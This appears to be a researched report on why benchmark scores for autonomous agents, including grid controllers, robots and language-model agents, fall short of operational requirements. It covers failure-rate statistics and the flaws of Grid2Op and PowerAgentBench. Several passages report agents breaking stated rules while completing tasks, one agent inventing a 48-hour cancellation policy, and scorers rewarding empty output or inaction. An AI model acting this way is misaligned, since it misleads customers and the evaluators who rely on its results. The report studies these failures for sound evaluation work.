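# The gap between benchmark results and operational requirements for autonomous systems in power grids, vehicles, robots and networks

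## What a benchmark score measures and what an operator needs

An autonomous system repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. Such systems already drive taxis and pick goods in warehouses, and researchers are developing others to help run electric grids and configure communication networks. Developers usually test them on standard sets of tasks and in computer simulations. These tests only partly measure what the utility, taxi company or factory using a system needs to know, such as how often it will fail in a year and what it will do when conditions change. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks, and describes discrepancies between operational requirements and the benchmarks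 researchers use to validate their systems.

### Terms and everyday examples

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A simulator is a computer model of a physical or digital environment that developers use to train or test a system. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the real environment's behaviour for a given purpose. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and carries it out, whether it is a language model that calls software tools or a controller that learned by trial and error.

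An operational requirement is a condition the system must meet in service. Some requirements are hard constraints, which means that violating them counts as failure no matter how well the system does the rest of the task.

A benchmark could score an agent that switches power lines by the number of simulated hours in which it keeps every customer supplied. Each line's temperature limit is a hard constraint, because an overheated conductor sags and can touch a tree, and no number of well-run hours makes up for that. A robotaxi must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, however smooth and quick the ride is. The usual score for a warehouse arm that moves bottles from a bin to a carton is the percentage of successful picks, but the operator also limits the force with which the arm may touch a person. *NetArena* (2025), a network benchmark, scores correctness and safety separately,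 and lists it as a safety violation when a language model adds a switch to a data centre without connecting it to anything.

Each of these systems also has an operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, speeds, weather, equipment) in which its operator may run it. The robotaxi's domain might be certain city streets in any weather except snow, and the arm's might be rigid objects under two kilograms. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when the design cannot handle a situation even though nothing has broken. In Al-Refai and colleagues' summary of the standard, developers should define the domain, detect when the system has left it, and then trigger a safe fallback. A fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue normally, such as pulling over or calling a person.

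### Averages and requirements

Most benchmarks report an average, such as 90 tasks completed out of 100, but operators tend to state their needs in other units. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from older industries. The US aviation regulator works to a target rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the nuclear regulator sets deadlines for the digital computers in reactors to respond. A force limit on a robot arm applies even to the worst contact in its working life, and a traffic law applies at every junction.

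An average score is hard to convert into any of these. To turn a success rate per task into a failure rate per day, an operator has to know how many tasks the system attempts each day. In an average, a badly formatted answer and a deleted database also count the same. Nor does an average show whether the system fails on the same tasks every time, which an operator can plan around, or on different ones each time. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but still be unacceptable on its own.

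### The rule of three

Even a perfect test record leaves room for failures, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

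(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credit the formula to Hanley and apply it when n is above 30.

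If a robot arm completes 500 test picks without an error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At one attempt every 30 seconds, the arm makes 2,880 attempts a day, so that limit allows about 17 failures a day. The arm may well do better, but the test is too short to show that it meets a factory's requirement of fewer than one failure a day. Showing that would take 3 × 2,880 = 8,640 attempts without a failure, or three days of nonstop work. In general, showing that failures happen less than once in a given period takes about three such periods without a failure.

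For cars the period is very long. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US traffic killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Their formula is the one above in another notation, C = 1 − R^n, where C is the confidence level, R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, and n is the number of miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

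This is the most favourable case because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate of the same size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years of driving. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety from fatal crashes before release, so developers also need other kinds of evidence. Simulators are appealing largely because road testing would take so many miles.

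A single failure during testing considerably increases the number of episodes needed to support a claim about a system's failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating learned controllers, includes a table of how many test episodes would support a claim that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time, at 90% confidence. The claim requires 45 episodes if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, and 105 if there are two. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the rule of three to set its sample size at a few hundred runs for each condition, in order to support a claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

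### When the bound does not apply

The derivation assumes that p stays the same from the first trial to the last day of service and that trials are independent, but both assumptions often fail in practice.

Suppose the robot arm made its 500 perfect picks on cardboard boxes, but one in ten items in the warehouse is a transparent bag. The test bounds the failure rate on boxes, but no number of trials on boxes can bound the rate on bags. The arm could drop every bag, failing 288 times a day, and still have a perfect test record. Engineers call this kind of difference between test and service conditions a distribution shift.

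A record of 275 million miles applies to the software version that drove them. After an update, p is unknown again, and the old miles count only if engineers can show separately that the update did not affect the relevant behaviour. Few developers would leave their software unchanged for the 12.5 years the test would take.

Five hundred attempts on the same ten bottles under the same lamp provide much less evidence than 500 attempts on different bottles, because the results are not independent. Failures in service may not be independent either, since a fault in shared software or the loss of a mobile network can stop a hundred vehicles at once. A low failure rate per vehicle does not rule out this kind of common-mode failure.

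More refined methods rely on the same assumptions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a procedure that recalculates, as testing proceeds, an upper bound on the chance of encountering a previously unseen failure. Testers may stop once the bound drops below a threshold they chose beforehand. This improves on fixing n in advance because the stopping point depends on the test results. In its basic form, however, the procedure requires test inputs to come independently from a single distribution, and that distribution changes when, for example, a warehouse starts to stock bags.

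Benchmarks are still useful, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when they provide strong evidence. If a system behaves harmfully in 1% of cases, requiring 299 clean trials keeps the risk of wrongly certifying it below 5%. The evidence weakens quickly for rarer behaviour. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely from a model that does harm once in 1,000 cases as from one that does so once in 2,000, so it does little to distinguish them. Kaur also requires that the test inputs represent those met in service and that good performance carry over beyond the test items, neither of which a larger sample can ensure.

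### What agent benchmarks score

Benchmarks for general-purpose agents, meaning language models that use software tools, mostly check whether the agent finished the job. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) describes how three of them score agents. OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer, checks the computer's final state. WebArena combines checks on the answer, the web address and the state of the page. AssistantBench compares the agent's answer with a reference answer.

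Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, object that scoring of this kind rewards an agent for reaching the goal by any method, including one that breaks a rule. They also modified TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips within a budget and other limits. In one variant the task ran to more than fifty steps without feedback, and in another the tools sometimes returned errors or incomplete output. Both changes lowered the share of constraints that the agents satisfied, and compliance fell more for explicit requirements such as the budget than for common-sense ones, so a plan could still look reasonable while breaking the user's stated limits.

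*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to include rules in the score. Its measure, completion under policy, credits a task only if the agent completes it without violating any of the rules attached to it. Three agents openly available at the time completed 24.3% of tasks on average, and 15.0% without a violation, so they broke at least one rule in more than a third of the tasks they completed. Completion under policy was 18.2% for tasks with one rule and 7.1% for tasks with five or more.

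Agents have improved a great deal since then, but they still score lower on tasks with rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-service tasks such as refunds and bookings. A task counts as a success only if every check passes, including checks on records the agent should not have changed. The systems succeeded in 66.8% of trials on tasks with explicit prohibitions and 82.1% of trials on the other tasks. They respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials, so in roughly a quarter of all trials with prohibitions, the agent obeyed them but failed to finish the permitted work. Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap between the two success rates.

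How often a successful run contains a violation depends heavily on what the scorer checks. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found that 95% to 99% of the successful runs it studied on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, broke no rule. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change to a booking usually fails the task. On AgentDojo, where task success and rule compliance are easier to separate, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines what agents tell the customer as well as what they write to the database. For one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, it analyzed 36 airline runs that had received full marks but been flagged by an automated judge, and confirmed faults in 34. In one of them, the agent told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that was not in the airline's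 policy, an error that a database check cannot detect.

Safety benchmarks provide little of the missing evidence on reliability. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) audited 40 benchmarks that test how safely agents behave in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. None has robustness and reliability as its primary subject, though seven touch on it. Of the 40, 34 run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited or synthetic tools, and only five use containers with real tools or live systems. Fixed rules decide the score in 28. In 24, the score covers only unsafe behaviour, not usefulness, so an agent that refuses every request would do very well.

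The same audit compared twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed, with an agreement score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some disagreement is to be expected, because four benchmarks are a small sample and they cover different dangers, from harmful requests to hidden instructions in web pages. Still, a good rank on one safety benchmark gives a buyer only weak evidence about how a model handles another hazard.

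### Running the same task again

A single run per task cannot show whether an agent would succeed on the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task of two benchmarks, GAIA (a set of research and office questions) and τ-bench (the predecessor of τ²-bench). They measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the result over all tasks. The formula measures repeatability separately from skill, so a task that an agent never solves scores 1, as does a task it always solves. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04.

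Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models performed well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, but many gave different results when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Among other limits, the study used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and neither benchmark involves a physical machine.

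An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, but below 100% accuracy, an average can conceal how consistent an agent is. In results from Banerjee and colleagues, the best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded on 85.53% of tasks on average over three rounds, and on 78.20% of tasks all three times. If its failures had been random, the second figure would have been about 63%, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. This helps an operator who can identify those tasks and keep them away from the agent. Other failures varied between rounds, however. The system passed exactly 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks changed outcome between the two.

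*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends the stricter count, the share of tasks on which all repeated trials succeed. It adds that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since a disaster in one run out of a hundred would barely affect the average.

### Errors in the scoring

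All these figures depend on the scorer being right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applies a checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, so success did not reliably indicate the ability being tested. Seven had flaws in how they judged the outcome, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

Benchmark scores can be too high or too low. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because the correct outcome for a request the agent should decline is an unchanged database. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it was supposed to summarise, stopped, and received a perfect score for an empty file. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that a scoring bug in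 HCAST, a set of software tasks, lowered the measured performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. It recommends that evaluators read the records of what the agent did.

Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3%, to be wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the scorer rejected it, and in seven the task was broken. One broken task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rate of wrong verdicts ranged from five of 23 on WebArena to none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks individual records in a business database. The sample contained no runs scored as successes, so it cannot be used to estimate how many failures are wrongly scored as successes.

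For an operator, those missed failures are the more dangerous kind. If the scorer misses a fraction m of all failures, a clean record bounds only the failures it can detect, so the rule of three's limit on the true failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × (1 − m)). If it misses half, the robot arm's 500 perfect picks would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.2%, or about 35 failures a day.

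## Power grids: agents tested on simulated networks

A transmission operator, the company that runs a region's high-voltage lines, must keep the flow on every line and the voltage at every substation within limits. Power divides among all available paths according to physical laws, so the operator cannot choose which line carries it. When a line fails, its share of the power shifts to the other lines at once. If one of those overheats and disconnects too, the failures can spread into a blackout. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, such as a line, transformer or generator.

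Suppose that two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), together carry 150 MW into a city. Each carries 75 MW, and every reading in the control room looks normal. The grid still breaks the N-1 rule, because the loss of one line would leave 150 MW on the other. The operator has to cut the transfer to 100 MW, or find another path for the rest, before anything fails. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, state the condition for every line e. In slightly simplified notation it reads

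max over all outages o of |f(e, o)| ≤ F(e)

where f(e, o) is the flow on line e after outage o, and F(e) is the line's limit. Voltages have to meet a similar condition.

When operators expect an overload, they can pay some power plants to produce more and others less, which is called redispatch. They can also change the grid's topology, meaning how lines are connected inside substations. Changing the topology costs almost nothing, whereas managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024. But a real grid has far too many possible topologies for operators to try each one in the time they have. When planning for the next day, German operators typically spend about 45 minutes on topology, and Belgian operators try to finish in under 30.

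### Learning to Run a Power Network

RTE, the French transmission operator, and several partners set up a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to encourage work on automatic grid controllers. Most leading entries use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, in this case in Grid2Op, a simulator that RTE developed. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted over 300 participants.

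Each test scenario covers one week in 2,016 five-minute steps, on all or part of a standard test grid with 118 substations. At every step the agent sees the complete state of the grid, including the flow on each line and the production and consumption at each substation. It can choose from more than 70,000 ways to switch lines and rearrange connections, or change the output of power plants at a cost. It may first simulate an action's effect on the current situation, but it does not know future demand, generation or failures.

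Grid2Op then calculates the new flows. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it, and its flow moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The agent must wait some hours before reconnecting a failed line, and it cannot operate the same equipment too often. The scenario ends when any substation loses part of its supply.

For each week, an agent scores −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for reaching the end. Cutting operating costs further could earn another 20 points, which no agent won. The final score is the average over 24 weeks. In one track, a programmed opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and the winning agent, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 59.26. There were nine weeks in this track that no agent finished, so the winner had at least nine blackouts. The score does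 not make this obvious, because an agent also earns points for the days before a blackout.

Grid operators need blackouts to be years apart, and 24 weeks would be too short to show that even if an agent had completed them all. At 95% confidence, 24 weeks without a blackout would still be compatible with a blackout in up to 12% of weeks.

The other track tested agents under distribution shift. Agents trained on grids where renewable sources supplied 10% to 30% of the energy, and the test used shares they had not seen. Each week at 17% or 22% was completed by at least one agent. The seven weeks that no agent finished all had shares of 27% or 32%, the latter slightly outside the training range. Baidu's agent won again with 51.06 points, but a program that used no learning came second with 49.32 by simulating a fixed list of 200 switching actions and choosing from them. The learned agents in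 the top ten also simulated their actions before taking them, so their results were partly due to the simulator.

### What the simulator leaves out

Grid2Op solves the full equations for alternating current, but only for the steady state at each five-minute step. It leaves out what happens between steps, such as a short circuit that lasts a fifth of a second and makes generators swing against each other. Its simple protection model removes a line after a set period of overload. Real protective relays also react to short circuits and abnormal voltages within fractions of a second, and they sometimes disconnect healthy equipment by mistake.

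The agent also has better data about the grid than an operator does. Real meters have errors, and some readings arrive late or not at all, so control-room software has to estimate the state of the grid. The 2020 competition also had no human operators working with the agent, so it did not test whether an agent would send them too many requests or hand over a problem too late.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark built on Grid2Op with the help of grid operators, lists further gaps. Real grids have hundreds to thousands of substations, and the simulator's demand and generation data are synthetic. Random line failures test only some of the outages that the N-1 rule covers, so an agent can survive a month even if a single untested failure would have made the grid collapse. Operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, whereas the simulator lets a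 line stay overloaded before disconnecting it. The simulator also allows some connections that the equipment in a real substation would not.

### Alarms and safety constraints

The 2021 edition of the competition added a simulated human operator. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), Marot, Donnot and colleagues tested whether an agent could warn a person before it failed, because they did not expect grid operators to deploy fully autonomous agents any time soon. An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. Each alarm used up one unit of the operator's attention, which recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. A blackout without a valid alarm took 200 points off the alarm score, which made up 30% of the total.

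The two best agents each completed 16 of 24 weeks. One gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts and the other before four, so about half of the failures would have caught the operator unprepared. The organisers concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet. They also tried a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out and another is overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that does nothing, but in only 10 with a more capable agent. The capable agent solved many of the problems that set off the alarm, so those alarms wasted the operator's attention. Simulating possible line failures in advance raised the figures to 21 and 13. An agent that fails less often may be harder to supervise, because its remaining failures have less obvious causes.

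Marchesini and colleagues extended the test from a week to a month and measured the share of the month that an agent kept the grid running. On a grid with 14 substations, the best standard learning algorithm reached 0.99. On the 118-substation grids, no algorithm exceeded 0.28, or about eight days. These were general-purpose algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, without the tuning that competition entries receive, so better results may be possible.

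The best-performing agents followed a rule to leave the grid alone, or return it to its original layout, while every line was below 95% of its capacity. Doing nothing is often correct on a grid, which also makes learning difficult. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) observes that learned controllers often end up doing nothing, because the default layout usually works and better ones are rare.

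The benchmark also expresses safety as constraints. One version forbids any loss of supply or splitting of the grid, and another limits the total number of overloads and forced disconnections. Even on the 14-substation grid, an algorithm designed for such constraints kept the grid running for less time than the unconstrained agents did and had worse overloads. This is a serious weakness for grid operators because meeting such constraints is central to their job.

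### Tools in control rooms

The AI tools that have reached grid operators recommend actions, and people do the switching. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey, reports that operators use a tool called GridOptions in their control rooms to plan for the next day's congestion. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions offers a set of plans, operators keep full control, and such deployments are still at an early stage. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar division of work for real-time operation, in which the assistant recommends an action with its predicted effect and a confidence level, and the dispatcher accepts it, asks for an explanation or looks for an alternative.

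As of May 2026, planners at two European operators were evaluating the program that Westerbeck and colleagues built at Elia Group, a Belgian grid company. The program is a genetic algorithm rather than a learned agent. It randomly changes and combines sets of switching actions and keeps the best. For speed, it searches with the direct-current approximation, a linear version of the grid equations that ignores voltage differences. In three minutes it examined 768,064 topologies on one grid and 512,128 on the other. It then checked the most promising candidates with the full alternating-current equations.

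Only 16.9% of the candidates on the second grid passed this check. About a quarter failed because overloads that had shrunk in the approximation either did not shrink in the full calculation or affected more lines. For many others, the full calculation found no solution, which may indicate a voltage collapse or just a numerical problem. The best candidates that passed still cut the total overload from 1,269 to 160 MW on one grid and from 2,637 to 905 MW on the other, though each result comes from a single moment on one past day. The program relies on the operators to check short-circuit currents and stability after a fault.

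### Searching for dangerous outages

Language-model agents are newer to this field, and their benchmarks test them on engineering studies rather than live control. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find the most dangerous pairs of simultaneous line failures. This N-2 check is harder than the one operators usually run. The pilot, published in June 2026, uses a standard test grid with 39 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect. Any of the grid's 46 branches (lines and transformers) can fail, which gives 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs.

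An agent may run an exact check, called a validation, on only 80 of the 1,035 pairs of lines, and then submits a ranked report of up to 20 pairs. To decide which pairs to check, it can use two tools that rank them roughly. One ranks them by how heavily loaded the lines are before anything fails, and the other by estimated flows after the outage. Another tool adjusts power plant output to reduce the danger. The scorer measures the severity of all 1,035 outages by adding up the overloads each one causes and a penalty if part of the grid is cut off.

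The benchmark measures recall, the share of the 20 worst outages that the agent identified, in three ways. Let T be the set of the 20 worst outages, V the outages the agent validated, and S those it submitted:

submitted recall = |S ∩ T| / 20

found recall = |V ∩ T| / 20

evidence-backed recall = |S ∩ V ∩ T| / 20

Suppose an agent validates six of the 20 worst outages but reports only five of them, then adds three more of the worst 20 by guessing. Its report contains eight of the worst 20, so its submitted recall is 0.40. Its found recall is 0.30, because it validated six, and its evidence-backed recall is 0.25, because it reported only five of those six. An engineer who has to defend the report would care most about evidence-backed recall, because it excludes lucky guesses.

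| Method | Outages validated | Found recall | Evidence-backed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search (no budget) | 1,035 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ranking by load before the outage | 80 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Mix of three rankings | 80 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Ranking by estimated flow after the outage | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Random choice | 80 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
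| Command-R | 19 on average | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 on average | 0.013 | 0.013 |

GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models, found an average of six of the 20 worst outages. A script that validated the top 80 pairs in the pre-outage load ranking found about ten. GPT-5.5 had access to the same ranking, so it could have matched the script by working down the list. The share it found varied widely between the eight versions of the grid, with a standard deviation of 0.214, which gives its average a standard error of about 0.08. The gap to the script is nearly three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

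The other models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 in effect followed the less useful ranking and did no better than random choice. Command-R found some severe outages but submitted a report in only one of the eight versions. Mistral-Nemo stopped long before its budget ran out.

None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by adjusting power plants. A script that adjusted them lowered the average severity of the 20 worst outages by 7.7%, so the available adjustments could have solved only a small part of the problem.

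### Why the false-safe rate cannot fall below 62%

For an operator, the worst mistake is a false-safe conclusion, which treats a dangerous outage as harmless or leaves it out of the report. The benchmark defines a false-safe rate for this purpose. If D is the set of dangerous outages, the rate is the share of D that is missing from the validated part of the report:

false-safe rate = 1 − |S ∩ V ∩ D| / |D|

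The pilot counts the most severe 5% of the 1,035 outages as dangerous, which makes 52. A report can hold at most 20 outages, so at least 32 dangerous ones are always missing:

false-safe rate ≥ 1 − 20/52 = 32/52 ≈ 62%

This minimum applies even to exhaustive search, which has a recall of 1.000, because the report is too short to list all 52 dangerous outages. The validation budget of 80 checks would be enough to cover them. A report with room for all 52 would allow a rate of zero.

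The published result tables do not include the false-safe rate, but the recall figures give a range for it. All of GPT-5.5's reported outages had been through validation, and on average six were among the worst 20 and therefore dangerous. The other 14 may or may not have been among the 52 dangerous outages, so its average false-safe rate was between 62% and 88%. For the script that used the load ranking, the range is 62% to 80%. An operator could not accept any rate in these ranges as evidence that a grid is secure, but the test's design rules out a good result, since even a perfect list of 20 would miss 32 of the 52.

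Mylonas and colleagues also point out that the pilot does not replace a full security analysis. It uses the direct-current approximation, so it cannot detect low voltages or voltage collapse, and it ignores limits on how far generators can support the voltage. All eight versions share the same 39-bus layout. The limit of 80 checks is artificial on a grid this small, since the Elia program used the same approximation to test hundreds of thousands of topologies, each against hundreds of outages, in three minutes. The limit represents larger studies in which checking everything would take too long. Stronger language models have appeared since June 2026, so the scores may understate what agents can now do.

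### Studies of the seconds after a fault

The companion benchmark *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the fast events that Grid2Op leaves out. It tests agents on two tasks using professional simulation software. In one, the agent must repair a computer model of a solar plant that reacts too strongly to voltage changes and fails all eight quality tests. The agent may change only four control settings, in at most five rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten attempts, usually in one round, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine. The real plant may still behave differently from a model that passes the tests.

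In the other task, the agent receives a list of ten short circuits lasting between 20 and 200 milliseconds. It must estimate their severity from similar past cases, simulate the three worst and test possible countermeasures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the full procedure in all ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, never completed it. Most failures of the two smaller models came from errors in operating the software, not from misjudging the faults.

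These results look much better than those on the 39-bus outage search, but the task is easier. The agent chooses from ten faults instead of 1,035 pairs, and its instructions set out seven steps. One step is to evaluate countermeasures, and every model that completed the task did so. The models in the outage search may therefore have skipped this work because nobody told them to do it, not because they couldn't.

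An agent that succeeds ten times out of ten on a single case could still have a failure rate of up to 26%. For one of the worst faults, all five models that completed the task overestimated the lowest voltage, putting it at 68% to 72% of normal when the simulation gave 66%. The error is small, but it makes the fault look less severe than it is. Zhang and colleagues say their tasks simplify the protection equipment and leave out the criteria that individual operators apply.

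### Agents backed by solvers

One way to make language models safer for this work is to stop them from doing the calculations. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it has passed an explicit check. The language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the result. The solver is a program that solves the grid's equations or an optimisation problem, and a separate check compares its result with physical and operating limits. If the check fails, the agent reports the failure and gives no numbers.

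In tests, language models calculated much more accurately when they could use a solver. Rojas and colleagues asked three models to calculate the power flows on a 118-bus grid from a description of the grid. The models were wrong by an average of 54 to 99 MW per line when working alone, and by less than 0.003 MW with a solver. In a test on 20 days of data from a car-charging site, language models that planned the charging themselves left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much requested energy undelivered as the best possible schedule. An agent that called a solver reproduced the best schedule every day. As Rojas and colleagues note, the agent was expected to match the solver. The test shows that it passed on the request and the answer without introducing errors, although it took about 30 seconds, compared with one second for the solver alone.

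Deciding what to do about a fault is harder, because the solver only evaluates proposed actions. The tutorial's GridDebugAgent, which uses the older model GPT-4o, tries to repair grids with overloads, bad voltages or no valid solution. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases, compared with three for the same model without a solver, and reduced total violations from 497 to 237. The comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution, because the model alone had one attempt while the agent had up to 50 rounds. Success also fell as the grids grew, from eight of 13 cases with 14 buses to six of 13 with 30 and three of 13 with 57. Real transmission grids are far larger. The final check still shows any remaining violations, so an operator would not mistake a partial repair for a complete one.

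A solver can check only the outages that the agent submits to it. In the 39-bus pilot, GPT-5.5 backed every outage in its report with an exact calculation but still missed an average of 14 of the 20 worst. A rule about reported numbers does not prevent an agent from missing dangerous outages and wrongly concluding that the grid is safe. For single failures, a straightforward remedy is to have ordinary software run the full list instead of letting the agent choose which outages to check. The Elia program does this for every topology it shows to planners.

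Checking every pair of failures soon becomes impractical. The larger of the two grids in the Elia study has 1,526 branches and therefore 1,163,575 pairs, about 1,500 times the 752 outages the program normally considers. Some method has to select which pairs to check, and in the pilot a simple ranking by load did this better than any of the language models.

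## Power grids: solar plants whose computer models failed to predict their shutdown

Grid studies rely on computer models of power plants, lines and substations. On 4 June 2022, a short circuit in West Texas led 14 solar sites to cut their output by about 1,700 MW, although the grid should have withstood the fault easily and engineers had studied the plants in simulation before connecting them. The plants ran on conventional automatic controls, not learned agents, but their failure is relevant because researchers now use the same kind of simulation to test agents on events that last seconds or less.

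### Inverters and ride-through

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the grid's alternating current by switching semiconductors on and off thousands of times a second under software control. Batteries and most modern wind turbines also connect through power electronics, and engineers call all such plants inverter-based resources. A conventional generator is a heavy rotating machine whose response to a fault depends largely on its construction. Engineers could rely on the well-established principles behind this response, according to *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, an article by the regional reliability organisation MRO. An inverter's response depends much more on how its manufacturer programmed it.

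During a short circuit, the voltage nearby collapses until relays disconnect the faulty equipment, usually within about a tenth of a second. Every plant in the area detects the drop. Ride-through is a plant's ability to stay connected during such a disturbance and return to normal output afterwards. But inverters have automatic protection, because excessive current or voltage can destroy their semiconductors almost instantly. An inverter may trip, or disconnect, or it may enter momentary cessation, in which it stays connected but stops producing current until the voltage recovers.

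If one plant trips, the rest of the grid can usually make up for it. But when many plants respond in the same way to the same voltage drop, the result is a common-mode failure, and a fault on one component can cause the grid to lose thousands of megawatts of generation.

### How engineers check a plant's model

Before a large plant connects to the grid, its owner gives the transmission planner a dynamic model, which calculates how the plant's output changes from moment to moment. The planner adds this model to a model of the surrounding grid, simulates faults and checks that the plant stays connected and the grid remains stable.

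There are two main kinds of dynamic model. A positive-sequence model treats the three phases of the grid as balanced and tracks the size and angle of the voltage, not its full waveform. It is fast enough to simulate half a continent, but it misses very short spikes and differences between phases. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model calculates the waveform itself in steps of microseconds, so it can represent an inverter's fastest controls, but it takes far more computing time and needs detailed information from the inverter's manufacturer.

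Engineers can check a plant's model in two ways, verification and validation, as defined in *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves reliability standards for the US grid. Verification compares the model's structure and settings with the documents that describe the plant. Validation compares the model's results with measurements. For example, engineers can feed the voltage recorded at a plant during a fault into its model and see whether the calculated output matches the recording. A new plant has no such recordings, so planners have to approve it before they can run the most informative test.

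### The Odessa disturbances

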